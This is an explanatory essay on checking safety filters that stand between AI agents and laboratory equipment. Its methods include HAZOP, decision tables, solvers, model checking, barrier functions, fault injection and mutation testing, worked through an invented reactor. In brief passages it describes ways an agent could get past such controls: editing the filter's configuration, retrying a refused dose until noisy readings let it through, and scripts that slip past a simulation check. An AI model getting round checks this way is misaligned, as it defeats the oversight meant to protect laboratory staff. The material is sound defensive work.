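Reviews miss some hazards because certain operations were excluded in advance. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, attributes most of the scenarios missing from its studies to clients who declined to review start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It says 70 to 80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation. The firm sells the reviews it recommends, so its figures need independent support, but the advice is easy to follow. For the reactor, it means adding nodes for changing the bottle of B, flushing the line, starting the stirrer and restarting after the filter has crashed.

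Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness. If a review finds 71% of the hazards and programmers turn each into a perfect rule, the filter still has no rule for the other 29%, unless those hazards are identified some other way. The percentages are too old and too few to predict the result for any particular laboratory, but they make a claim of completeness based on one HAZOP hard to believe.

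### Drafting the worksheet with software

Going through every guide word for every node is tedious, so it is an obvious candidate for automation. Taylor (2017), in *Automated HAZOP revisited*, returns to this automation research, which long predates language models. Cameron and colleagues judged the attempts at semi-automation up to 2017 not fully satisfactory.

*Towards phenomena-based HAZOP support* (Contessotto, 2024), a master's thesis from Padua, shows how such a program works. A person first converts the flow diagram into a graph whose nodes are process variables, accumulated quantities and risks, connected according to mass and energy balances. The program then follows every path from a deviation to a risk and writes the results in a table. Contessotto tested the method on a reactor with two pumped feeds, using a worked example from the British HAZOP standard as the benchmark. He found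 the automated method faster and easier to scale up, but still regarded manual analysis as essential for depth, context and validation. The program can also find only what is in the graph, so it cannot trace a path to unreacted B, for example, if nobody has drawn a node for it.

A language model can draft rows from a written procedure without a graph, which makes it far easier to use but also makes its gaps harder to see. The survey of 31 STPA papers by Qi, Dong and colleagues includes one that used ChatGPT, on autonomous vehicles, but does not report how many hazards ChatGPT found or missed. That paper dates from 2023, so even a detailed result would be little evidence of how well the models of 2026 perform.

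A laboratory that wants to use a current model can measure what the model adds to the review. The team should finish its own worksheet first, because people who have read a plausible draft tend to correct it instead of thinking afresh. The model then produces a second worksheet from the same documents, and the chemist sorts its extra rows into real hazards, duplicates and nonsense. If the model adds three real hazards and forty rows of nonsense, the team can decide whether finding those hazards was worth an hour of sorting, which it probably was for a reactor that can reach 110 °C.

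The overlap formula is less trustworthy when comparing a model with a human team than when comparing two human teams. A model trained on published HAZOPs will be good at finding the deviations that appear in them, and so will the team. Both reviews are likely to miss that the coupling on a particular stirrer has already snapped twice, unless the technician takes part or someone includes the repair log in the documents.

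## Inspection and proof of a small rule set

A team that has turned its HAZOP worksheet into rules can check them before connecting them to a reactor. It can look for rules that contradict each other and situations that no rule covers. If the rule set is small, people can go through every case by hand. For a larger set, they can use software that proves a statement about all possible commands, whereas a test covers only the commands somebody tried. Both methods work far better on simple rules, which is a major reason to keep filters simple.

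### The argument for a simple filter

The argument comes mostly from computer security. It has four premises:

1. Errors in a protective mechanism stay hidden in normal use.
2. If people attack the mechanism and fail, it may still contain errors.
3. People therefore have to examine all of it, and they can finish only if it is small.
4. For the same effort, a simpler program fails less often.

It follows that safety should depend on as little software as possible, and that every command should have to go through that software.

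Saltzer and Schroeder call this "economy of mechanism" in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In a passage that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, for a security course, they explain that people doing normal work rarely try a forbidden path, so nobody notices when it is open, and someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line. The reactor's missing lower temperature limit is an error of this sort. A group that always runs the reaction at 40 °C could use the filter for years without finding it. An AI agent that tries unusual settings might find it sooner, but it would be running a real reaction when it did.

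The second and third premises appear in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. At the time, "tiger teams" tested computers by trying to break into them. Their success depended heavily on who was in the team, and if a team failed, the security of the system was still unknown. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is allowed. The monitor has to resist tampering, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The report gives GCOS III as a counterexample, an operating system with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which nobody could examine in full.

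A laboratory filter can fail these requirements even with only six rules. If a technician can start the pump from the manufacturer's own program, the filter doesn't run every time. If the agent can edit the configuration file, the filter doesn't resist tampering. The rules also rely on the code that reads commands, converts units and updates the laboratory state, so that code has to be small too.

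Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, puts the fourth premise as a formula. He models the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing as

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the complexity of the program, E the effort its developers put into making it reliable, and k a constant. Halving the complexity then does as much good as doubling the effort. This is a modelling assumption and not a measured law, so it supports the direction of the argument better than any particular number.

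Sha's remedy still allows complex software. Suppose somebody has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They can run the fast program and give its output to the slow one. If the list is already in order, the slow program confirms this in a single pass. Otherwise, it sorts the list. The result is correct either way, and the process is usually quick.

### Whether simple rules are too crude for chemistry

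It is often harder to recognise a safe reaction than a sorted list. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* argues that nobody can tell from the code alone whether a command is safe, because safety depends on physical details such as the liquid level in a well or an earlier failure. In one of its experiments, an agent tried to lower all eight channels of a pipetting robot into a trough. The simulator rejected the move because it calculated that eight tips span 72.0 mm, more than the trough's length of 71.2 mm. The agent then used seven channels.

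*PUDA* checks that a command has a known name, the required inputs, valid types and values within the allowed range. "Dose B at 4 mL/min" passes these checks whether the flask is at 40 °C or 5 °C, so a filter that makes only these checks would miss a dose given at the wrong temperature.

One reply is to restrict the scope. For a single reaction in a single flask, requiring the contents to measure at least 35 °C is a crude but workable substitute for a model of how fast B reacts. It will cause some false alarms, perhaps at 33 °C, where the reaction would have been fine. However, a group that changes its chemistry every week has to work out new limits every week, and it may be tempted to keep the old ones.

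Another reply is to keep the complex prediction outside the part that people have to trust. The laboratory can run a detailed simulation as well as the simple filter, and let a command through only if both pass it:

pass(c) = filter(c) AND simulation(c).

A bug in the simulation may then block a safe command, but it can never release one that the filter rejects. This works as long as the simple filter covers the serious hazards. If only the simulation tracks unreacted B, protection against that hazard depends on the simulation, regardless of the simulation's position in the diagram.

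Sometimes a measurement can replace the prediction. Suppose the filter allows at most 5 mL of B at a time, and allows the next portion only after the measured heat shows that the last one has reacted. With the invented figures for this reactor, B releases 600 J per millilitre and warming the contents by 1 °C takes 480 J, so a portion that fails to react can add only about 6 °C later. The planned 40 mL takes eight portions, and checking the rule requires no model of the reaction rate. This approach does not work for some hazards, such as a mixture that explodes as soon as two liquids touch, because there is no heat to measure beforehand.

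### A decision table for the dosing pump

A decision table lists every combination of conditions and shows which rules apply to each. For the dosing pump, leave aside the limits on rate and volume and suppose that the team has written these six rules:

- R1: refuse every dose if the stirrer blades are not moving liquid.
- R2: refuse reagent B if the contents are below 35 °C.
- R3: pass the inhibitor if the contents are above 70 °C.
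- R4: pass reagent B if the blades are moving liquid and the contents are between 35 and 70 °C.
- R5: pass the inhibitor if the blades are moving liquid and the contents are at 70 °C or below.
- R6: refuse reagent B if the blades are not moving liquid and the contents are below 35 °C.

They depend on four yes/no conditions, which give 16 rows.

| Row | Blades moving liquid | At least 35 °C | Above 70 °C | Inhibitor (otherwise B) | Rules that apply | Verdict |
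|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | R3 | pass |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | none | **uncovered** |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | R5 | pass |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | R4 | pass |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | R3 | impossible |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | no | R2 | impossible |
| 7 | yes | no | no | yes | R5 | pass |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no | R2 | refuse |
| 9 | no | yes | yes | yes | R1, R3 | **conflict** |
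| 10 | no | yes | yes | no | R1 | refuse |
| 11 | no | yes | no | yes | R1 | refuse |
| 12 | no | yes | no | no | R1 | refuse |
| 13 | no | no | yes | yes | R1, R3 | impossible |
| 14 | no | no | yes | no | R1, R2, R6 | impossible |
| 15 | no | no | no | yes | R1 | refuse |
| 16 | no | no | no | no | R1, R2, R6 | refuse |

No rule covers row 2, where a script would add more B while the flask is stirred and already above 70 °C. Whoever wrote R4 probably thought that allowing B up to 70 °C also meant refusing it above that temperature, but R4 only covers the first case. A filter that refuses by default would stop the dose anyway. The team should still write the missing rule, in case somebody later changes the default.

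Row 9 is the familiar conflict over adding inhibitor to an unstirred flask. R1 blocks the dose and R3 allows it, and the table can't show which is right. If the inhibitor is harmless in an unstirred flask, a poorly mixed dose is probably better than none, and R3 should take priority. If the inhibitor gives off heat where it collects, the chemist may give R1 priority instead.

R6 is redundant. Whenever it applies, R1 and R2 already refuse the command, so deleting it changes no verdict. Leaving it in does no harm today, but raising the limit from 35 °C to 40 °C would require changing three rules instead of two.

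Rows 5, 6, 13 and 14 describe contents that are below 35 °C and above 70 °C at once. One thermometer cannot give both readings at the same time, but two could if at least one were faulty. In that case, the filter should refuse B and raise an alarm.

With k yes/no conditions, the table has 2^k rows. At ten seconds per row, a reader could check the 1,024 rows for ten conditions in under three hours, but the 1,048,576 rows for twenty conditions would take about 121 days of nonstop work. Merging rows helps, as when R1 covers all eight rows in which the blades are not moving liquid, but merging by hand can hide a row that needed a different verdict.

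### From tables to solvers

Software has checked rules this way for decades. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on chemotherapy. The checker grouped the rules by what they determined, tabulated the combinations of conditions, and reported conflicts, redundant rules and missing rules. It treated every combination as needing a rule, so a doctor still had to pick out the combinations that could never occur in a patient.

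Heimdahl and Leveson (1996), in *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements*, applied the idea to TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. They represented the conditions with binary decision diagrams, which store a large table compactly by sharing the parts that repeat. Their method treated numerical comparisons as unrelated yes/no questions, so it reported some errors that could not happen. Row 13 for the pump is an example, because R1 and R3 conflict there at a temperature that would have to be both below 35 °C and above 70 °C.

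A modern solver avoids this false report because it also checks the arithmetic. Let T be the temperature of the contents, and let m and i be the answers to "are the blades moving liquid?" and "is it the inhibitor?". The solver finds a gap by looking for values of m, i and T at which none of the conditions of R1 to R6 holds. It first chooses yes or no for each comparison, then checks whether any temperature fits those choices. If it has chosen yes for both T < 35 and T > 70, it finds that no temperature fits and never tries that pair again. For these rules it would return something like "m = yes, i = no, T = 71", which is row 2.

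The other checks work the same way. To find a conflict, the solver searches for values at which one rule passes a command and another refuses it. To test whether R6 is redundant, it searches for values at which R6 refuses a command and no other rule does. If it proves there are none, the team can delete R6 without changing any verdict.

Solvers are especially good at finding errors at the edges of ranges. If a programmer writes R4 as 35 < T < 70 instead of 35 ≤ T ≤ 70, neither R2 nor R4 applies at exactly 35 °C, because R2 covers only contents below 35 °C. A person reading the rules could easily miss this error, but a solver finds it without trying every temperature because it works with the inequalities themselves.

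The chemistry is more difficult for a solver. It can easily compare a temperature with a fixed limit or add a recorded volume to a requested one. Multiplying two unknown quantities, such as a pump rate and a duration, is harder, and the solver may be unable to handle a reaction rate that grows exponentially with temperature. Another advantage of a simple filter is therefore that solvers can check its rules.

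Some checks can run before an experiment starts. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming language for laboratories-on-a-chip, small devices that move droplets or streams of liquid. The language assigns chemicals to reactivity groups and works out which groups a mixture may belong to. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, rejects any program that would bring conflicting groups together or use the same fluid twice. Unlike a table of pairs, this check follows a mixture through the whole program. But the guarantee depends on correct group assignments, and two chemicals from compatible groups can still overheat if somebody combines enough of them.

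### Hazards spread over several commands

The cold-reactor accident takes at least three commands: cool the jacket, dose B and warm the jacket again. A table for single commands can't reveal it, so people use a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of steps a model allows and reports any that ends in a dangerous state.

The model has to leave out a lot of detail for the search to finish. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) deal with this in two stages. They studied a workstation where a person puts a part in front of a robot and starts it from a control panel. A laser scanner stops the robot if the person comes too close, but the person can switch this protection off. The researchers modelled the person and the robot as simple state machines and left out all timing, so the robot could stop at once or too late. Software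 then worked out every behaviour that could bring the person into the workspace while the robot was running. The result had 90 states and 182 transitions and contained 22 dangerous sequences of human actions within a limit of ten events.

They then ran those sequences in a detailed simulation to see how dangerous each one was. In their experiments, the two stages together found significantly more hazards than simulation alone. Because the simple model comes first, it needs to err on the side of caution. The simulation can rule out the false reports a cautious model produces, but it never tests a danger that the simple model leaves out. For the small reactor, a cautious model might have only three levels of unreacted B (none, some and a lot) and let B collect whenever the flask is cold.

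SMOF, the safety monitoring framework for robots that turns HAZOP results into rules, uses a model checker to choose the rules as well as check them. Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *SMOF* and apply it to an industrial robot with an arm on a moving base, where a typical hazard is driving fast with the arm extended. The same steps would work as follows on the reactor.

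The team begins with a hazard analysis and picks one dangerous outcome. It writes this as a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold and that the filter can observe. For example, if the mixture decomposes above 75 °C, the invariant is T ≤ 75 °C.

The team then sets a warning region below the 75 °C limit, because a filter that acts only at the limit acts too late. The width of the region depends on how far the temperature can still rise after the filter stops the pump. With 5 mL portions, this rise is about 6 °C, so the region has to begin at about 68 °C, or lower if the thermometer is slow. R4 therefore contains an error. It lets a portion start at 70 °C, and the flask could then reach 76 °C. The decision table could not have shown this error, because R4 is consistent with all the other rules.

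The team then lists the available interventions, such as stopping the pump, and states what each one does. The model checker tries them in the warning region and keeps those that pass two tests. The safety test requires that no sequence of events leads to the dangerous state. The permissiveness test requires that the equipment can still do its job, because otherwise the easiest safe rule would be to keep everything switched off. The weaker version of this test checks that useful states can be reached from the starting state, while the stricter version checks that they can be reached from every state the system can get into.

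| Candidate rule | Can the flask exceed 75 °C? | Can the pump still dose B? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Never dose B | No | No |
| Stop the pump at 68 °C for good | No | Only until the first stop |
| Stop the pump at 68 °C and allow B again once the flask has cooled | No | Yes |

The third rule passes the weaker permissiveness test but fails the stricter one. Only the last rule passes every test. A laboratory might still prefer the third because it requires someone to look at the flask before dosing resumes.

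Sometimes no rule passes both tests. Without the portion rule, the flask could hold 30 mL of unreacted B, enough to raise the temperature by about 37 °C. The warning region would then have to begin just below 38 °C, which would put the planned reaction, at 40 °C, inside it. The team would have to change the equipment or the procedure, because no limit could make that experiment both safe and possible.

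SMOF also checks that the rules for different invariants work together, since two interventions that are safe on their own may conflict. The results depend on whether the interventions have the effects stated in the model. If stopping the pump stops the flow of B in the model, but in reality B keeps siphoning through the tube, the proof does not apply to the real pump.

### Checking the program as well as the rules

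A correct table is of little use if the program doesn't follow it. The Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario used software to decide when its emergency systems should shut a reactor down. In the late 1980s, the Canadian regulator wanted evidence beyond testing before it would license the plant. *Assessment of Safety-Critical Software in Nuclear Power Plants* (Parnas, Asmis and Madey, 1991) describes the resulting inspection.

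One team turned the requirements into tables that gave the right output for every case. Another worked from the code and wrote tables of what each piece of the program did. A third compared the two sets of tables, and a fourth audited the work. The second team did not start from the requirements tables, so it was less likely to mistake what the program was meant to do for what it did. Engineers had to correct or justify the discrepancies found in the comparison. The inspection took a lot of work and delayed the licence. The regulator eventually let the reactor run, but required the owner to redesign the software so that people could review and change it more easily. The case supports inspection, but it also shows how slow and laborious inspection becomes when nobody has planned for it from the start.

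A laboratory can copy the method on a small scale. The chemist fills in the 16 rows from the worksheet, and a programmer who hasn't seen the chemist's answers fills in the same rows from the filter's code. Comparing the two sets of answers takes minutes, and any difference means that either the code or somebody's understanding of it is wrong.

Amazon combined proof with testing in developing Cedar, a language for rules about who may use which data. Cedar's software takes a request, looks up the rules that permit or forbid it, and returns a verdict, much as a laboratory filter does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) describes how the developers wrote the system twice, once as a short, readable model and once as the fast program that customers use. They used a computer to prove properties of the model, then gave both versions the same random inputs and investigated every difference.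 In this method, called differential testing, the proven model acts as the test oracle, the independent source of the right answer.

The developers found four bugs while working on the proofs, all in the component that checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. Random testing found another 21 in various parts of the system. The two counts can't be compared directly because the methods cover different things. The proofs are about the model, so they cannot find a mistake that exists only in the fast program. Random testing compares the outputs of the model and the fast program, and it misses any mistake they share.

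The generator of random test commands should choose values exactly at the filter's limits much more often than it would by chance. Suppose the limits are 35.00 °C and 5.00 mL/min, and the program goes wrong only when a command has exactly those two values. If the generator picks temperatures from 0 to 100 °C and rates from 0 to 10 mL/min, both in steps of 0.01, that combination comes up about once in ten million commands. A million tests would have only about a one in ten chance of including it.

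In Cedar, a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it, which removes conflicts and makes the proofs easier. That is sensible for access to files but would be dangerous for the pump. In row 9 of its table, this precedence would withhold the inhibitor from an overheating flask.

### Proofs about the process itself

Everything so far concerns rules or programs. *Safe-SDL* proposes to prove something about the laboratory too, by means of a control barrier function. This is a quantity h that is positive while the equipment is safe and falls to zero at the edge of the permitted region. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

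dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) shrinks to zero along with h. The closer the equipment gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If the condition always holds, equipment that starts inside the region never leaves it.

To apply the condition, the filter has to know how commands affect the equipment. *Safe-SDL* assumes a model of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u,

where x is the condition of the laboratory, u the command, f what happens without any command, and g the effect the command adds. For the reactor, let u be the pump rate in mL/min, and suppose that B reacts on arrival and the jacket removes 60 W. Each mL/min of B gives off 10 W, so the contents warm at

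dT/dt = (10u − 60)/480 °C per second.

Take h = 75 − T and α(h) = 0.001h per second. The condition then works out as

u ≤ 6 + 0.048·(75 − T).

The filter allows about 7.7 mL/min at 40 °C and 6.2 mL/min at 70 °C. At 75 °C it allows 6 mL/min, the rate at which the jacket removes heat exactly as fast as B produces it. A limit that varies with temperature is more flexible than a fixed one, and the mathematics is sound.

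In a cold reactor, B can collect without reacting, which breaks the model's assumption that B reacts as it is added. If the flask then warms up, the accumulated B might release 100 W with the pump switched off. The model would predict that the contents cool by 0.125 °C per second (7.5 °C a minute), but they would warm by 5 °C a minute, and no pump rate could stop the warming. *Safe-SDL* states that the method requires commands to have enough influence over the quantities that matter for safety, and here the pump command does not. Adding the amount of unreacted B to x would help, but somebody would then have to measure how fast B reacts at each temperature and find a way to estimate how much is left.

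The guarantee also requires that the filter can observe and correct the process continuously, but laboratory commands come one at a time, and a ten-minute dose is a single command. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a transaction protocol. The software records the request, locks the equipment, takes a snapshot of its condition, simulates the whole operation and checks the result against the limits. It carries out the command only after these steps, then confirms the outcome. The sequence is sensible, but its safety depends partly on the simulation, which the barrier-function proof does not cover.

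*Safe-SDL* acknowledges some of these limits. It recommends proving a small safety kernel and testing the rest by ordinary means, and notes that the proven parts of such systems are usually a small fraction of the code. It provides little evidence from real laboratories. In its main example, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once, a simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, and the filter blocks the plan until the planner spreads the addition over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but gives no measurements from it, and leaves empirical results from deployment to a future version.

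Zhang, Wu and colleagues published a follow-up, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, in October 2026, with one of the same contact authors. It keeps the name Safe-SDL for the filter but no longer uses barrier functions. The new design checks each command before it goes out, then monitors the equipment against a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over a period of time. The formula requires the temperature and contact force to stay below their limits, and the robot to keep its distance from the glassware, throughout the period.

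Since degrees, newtons and millimetres can't be compared directly, the monitor divides each margin by a fixed scale and uses the smallest result. At 71 °C, with a limit of 75 °C and a scale of 10 °C, the temperature margin is 0.4. At 30 mm from a vial, with a minimum of 20 mm and a scale of 50 mm, the distance margin is 0.2. A filter set to intervene below 0.25 would stop the robot because of the distance margin alone.

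The design is more modest than a barrier function because a monitor can check only what the sensors have already recorded. Zhang and colleagues say that predicted measurements do not certify future safety, and they want checks on the real hardware for what can go wrong between two readings. The formula does not cover chemical hazards, which they leave to separate controls and human approval. They have built the software that controls and logs the devices, but the safety filter is still a proposal, and they list systematic hardware and safety validation as unfinished. Neither publication therefore shows how many hazards such a filter would miss in a working laboratory, or how many safe commands it would block.

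### Proving the wrong property

Suppose a solver finds no gaps or conflicts in the corrected rules, a model checker confirms that they still allow useful work, and the program agrees with its proven model on every test. The team has then proved, among other things, that the pump never starts dosing B while the thermometer reads less than 35 °C.

That temperature is only a proxy for the build-up of unreacted B that the team wants to prevent, and the proxy can fail even when the catalyst is present. The thermometer may have slipped out of the liquid into warm air. A new bottle of B may be twice as concentrated, so that a 5 mL portion can add 12 °C instead of 6. In each case the flask becomes dangerous even though the proof remains valid. Anderson set a similar limit on the reference monitor, which depends on working hardware and on other measures to identify the users and protect the building.

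Formal methods still help with this problem indirectly. Somebody writing "T ≤ 75 °C" has to decide which temperature is meant, where to measure it and why the limit is 75, which often exposes a disagreement that a sentence in a safety manual would have hidden. Engineers can also alter a rule deliberately to see whether their checks detect the change, but this tests the checks, not the choice of property. The link between the temperature and the unreacted B comes from the chemist's measurements and the hazard review. If the chemist and the reviewers both overlooked the missing catalyst, the rule set will still pass the solver's checks for completeness and consistency, even though the reactor can overheat.

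## Tests with deliberately planted faults

A solver can prove that the pump's rules don't contradict one another, but not that the pump will stay off when the stirrer coupling has snapped. To test this directly, engineers loosen the coupling on purpose, try to send a dose of B and watch whether the pump runs. This method, called fault injection, tests the rules together with everything they rely on, including the sensors, the unit conversions and the laboratory state.

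### How to run a planted-fault test

The team starts with a fault model, a list of where each fault goes, what it changes and when it begins. The HAZOP worksheet is a good source of faults because the team can reproduce most of the causes in it. To reproduce deviation D1, for example, the team loosens the coupling, leaves the motor running and doses B.

Before the test, someone writes down the correct verdict, which must come from a test oracle, a source independent of the filter. If the tester copies a limit from the filter's configuration file and that limit is wrong, the tester's verdict and the filter's will be wrong in the same way. For the reactor, the oracle could be the chemist's worksheet together with a second thermometer that the filter doesn't read.

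Each fault also needs a control run of the same script without the fault, which the filter should allow. Otherwise a filter that refuses everything would pass every test. The tester should also read the reason for each refusal. If the filter refuses the dose because the flask has cooled to 30 °C, the tester has learned nothing about the coupling.

A planted fault can also fail to take effect. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, planted faults in simulated robot arms and used the simulator's records to confirm that each one had taken effect before checking whether the robot had broken a safety requirement. Without that confirmation, a robot might be credited with withstanding a fault that never occurred. The team planned 74 combinations of task, robot controller and type of fault, and got valid evidence for 63. They recorded separately whether the robot finished its task. In 82 valid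 runs it did so but still broke a safety requirement, so task completion is a poor measure of safety.

### Where to plant the faults

A filter can go wrong at several points between the script and the pump, and each needs its own faults.

| Place | Planted fault | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A misplaced decimal point turns 4 mL/min into 40 | Refuse the dose |
| Script | Somebody deletes the line that starts the stirrer | Refuse the first dose |
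| Sensor reading | The thermometer shows 38 °C when the contents are at 28 °C | Refuse if a second thermometer disagrees |
| Timing | A passed dose waits in a queue for twenty minutes while the flask cools | Check again before the pump starts |
| The filter itself | The tester stops the filter program during a run | The pump driver refuses every dose |

In the script fault, every remaining command has sensible values, so a filter that checks only values will pass them all. In the sensor fault, the filter cannot detect the error with only one thermometer, so the test may show that the laboratory has to buy another.

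*EAST* includes two useful timing faults. One delays the commands to a robot arm by four control steps, and the other makes one arm release an object before the other is ready to take it. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a method for testing vehicle systems, lists sensor faults that can be reused: gain, offset, stuck-at, delay, noise, packet loss, drift and spike. Suppose the flask's contents are actually at 28 °C. An offset of 10 degrees gives a reading of 38 °C, and a gain error of 1.3 gives 36.4 °C. A reading stuck at 40 °C, or one taken before the flask cooled, looks normal. In all these cases the filter will pass a dose that the 35 °C rule should stop. Packet loss is easier to handle, because a filter with a maximum age for its readings will refuse the dose once the last reading has expired.

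Noisy sensor readings can let a forbidden dose through if an AI agent keeps retrying it. Suppose a rule refuses a dose when the temperature reading is below 35 °C. The contents are at 34 °C, but one reading in five comes out at 35 °C or more. The filter then has an 80% chance of correctly refusing a single dose, so a tester who tries it once will probably conclude that the rule works. But if each reading is independent, an agent that retries a refused dose ten times has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of getting it through. The fault model should therefore include retries.

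### From simulation to real equipment

Testing a filter means deliberately sending it dangerous commands, which it may fail to stop. It therefore makes sense to begin in simulation, where a failure does no harm. A simulation can run through thousands of faults overnight, but it can only reproduce behaviour that somebody has programmed.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe a filter for a physics laboratory that traps ions. The filter first runs each script in a simulation and compares every operation with the device's limits. The simulated photon counter always reports zero, so if a script responds differently to zero and higher counts, the simulation runs only the response to zero. The filter rejects scripts in which it detects this pattern, but Wang and colleagues say that a script written differently may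 get past it. A simulation of the reactor could have the same weakness. If a script adds more B whenever the measured heat is low, and B always reacts promptly in the simulation, the simulated run will never include the extra dose.

The next stage uses mock equipment, with cheap robot arms, cardboard instruments and plastic vials. This adds the behaviour of real motors and communication, and a collision costs little.

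The last stage uses the real equipment with harmless materials. For the reactor, water can replace A and B. A balance under the flask measures how much the pump has actually delivered, and a small electric heater in the water can give off the same 40 W of heat as the planned reaction. The tester can then loosen the coupling, stop the circulator or unplug the thermometer without risking a runaway reaction. Tests with water can't show how fast B builds up in the cold, so that rate still has to come from the chemist's measurements.

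If a fault first shows up on the real equipment, the team should add it to the simulation, where the computer can repeat it after every change to the rules.

### Mutation testing of the rules

Testers can also plant faults in the rules, to find out whether their tests would notice a bad rule. A program makes many copies of the rule set, changes one detail in each and runs all the tests on every copy. Programmers call the altered copies mutants. As *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) explains, the tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is

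score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant is one whose change makes no difference to any verdict.

After the corrections of the earlier reviews, the filter might pass a dose of B only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. The stirrer blades are moving liquid.
2. The contents are at 35 °C or above.
3. The contents are below 68 °C.
4. The rate is at most 5 mL/min.
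5. The dose is at most 5 mL.
6. The recorded contents plus the dose come to at most 450 mL.

The program makes five mutants from each of the five numerical conditions. It raises the limit by 10%, lowers it by 10%, changes whether the limit itself is allowed (≤ becomes <, for example), reverses the comparison, or deletes the condition. It makes two more by reversing or deleting the stirrer condition, for a total of 27.

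A hurried tester might write only three tests. The first doses 4 mL at 4 mL/min into 200 mL of stirred liquid at 40 °C, and the filter should pass it. The second repeats the first with the stirrer stopped, the third repeats the first at 20 °C, and the filter should refuse both. These tests kill only 8 of the 27 mutants: the six reversed comparisons, the deleted stirrer condition and the deleted lower temperature limit. All three tests would still succeed if somebody deleted the upper temperature limit.

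Tests just either side of each limit do much better. Suppose the equipment distinguishes steps of 0.1.

| Condition | Should pass | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blades moving liquid | Yes | No |
| Lower temperature limit | 35.0 °C | 34.9 °C |
| Upper temperature limit | 67.9 °C | 68.0 °C |
| Rate | 5.0 mL/min | 5.1 mL/min |
| Dose | 5.0 mL | 5.1 mL |
| Contents plus dose | 450.0 mL | 450.1 mL |

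These twelve tests detect all 27 mutants. If somebody lowers the 35 °C limit, the filter wrongly allows the dose at 34.9 °C. If somebody raises it, or changes ≥ to >, the filter wrongly refuses the dose at 35.0 °C. The tests belong in simulation, where the tester can give the filter an exact reading, because nobody can hold a real flask at 34.9 °C for long.

Each test has to violate one condition and keep the other five at normal values. If the tester stops the stirrer and cools the flask in the same test, the filter will refuse the dose for two reasons. Somebody could then delete either condition, and the filter would still refuse the dose.

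A filter can get a perfect score and still have problems with its rules. For instance, deleting the redundant rule R6 produces an equivalent mutant, which no test can distinguish from the original filter. More seriously, a program can mutate only existing rules, so no mutant will reveal whether the filter lacks a rule about starting the stirrer over a layer of unmixed B. The score also doesn't show whether 68 °C is the right limit, because the tester chose the test temperatures, 67.9 and 68.0 °C, to match it.

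*Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* reports that software testers usually consider a score above 80% good and one above 90% exceptional, though no threshold is universal. For a safety filter it is better to look at each surviving mutant, because the score counts them all equally, however dangerous they are. A mutant that raises the upper temperature limit from 68 to 74.8 °C lets a portion start at 74 °C, and an unreacted portion could then heat the flask to 80 °C, where the mixture decomposes. A mutant that changes "at most 5 mL/min" to "less than 5" only makes the filter occasionally refuse a scientist's dose.

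Software engineers have applied the same small edits to other systems. *STMutants* (2026), a collection of mutated programs for industrial controllers, includes a comparison changed from ≥ to > and an OR changed to AND. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) mutated the rules themselves, as in the reactor example. Eight kinds of change to 113 medical rules produced 2,279 mutants, or about twenty per rule. A computer can easily check that total, but it is far too many to check by hand.

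Ordinary tests often seem to overlook a missing prohibition. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 faulty versions (mutants) of ten systems in which several AI agents share tools and some agents are forbidden to use certain tools. They ran each test three times and took the majority result, because a language model can behave differently each time. The best ordinary set of tests scored only 56% on forbidden tool calls. Ordinary tests detected a deleted restriction in only 19 to 28% of cases, probably because most of them checked whether the agents completed their tasks, which agents can usually do without the restriction.

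*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes tests of a program that checks evidence files and refuses bad ones. Hill disabled the program's 112 refusals one at a time, and the tests failed to detect 75 of these changes. He then repaired four known defects and added tests for them, but the tests still detected only 37 of the original 112. Writing a test for each refusal raised the result to 112 of 119. These results come from one author measuring his own software, and the last is partly built in because he wrote the tests to detect exactly those changes. The counts are still a good reason for a laboratory to write at least one test for every rule in its filter, even if it has fixed all its known bugs.

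### RABIT's rules and checks

The most informative published test of a laboratory filter comes from the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, which automates organic chemistry. Students there write short Python scripts to control equipment that includes a robot arm, a solid-dosing device, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. Small mistakes can be expensive. For example, the dosing device's glass door has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it.

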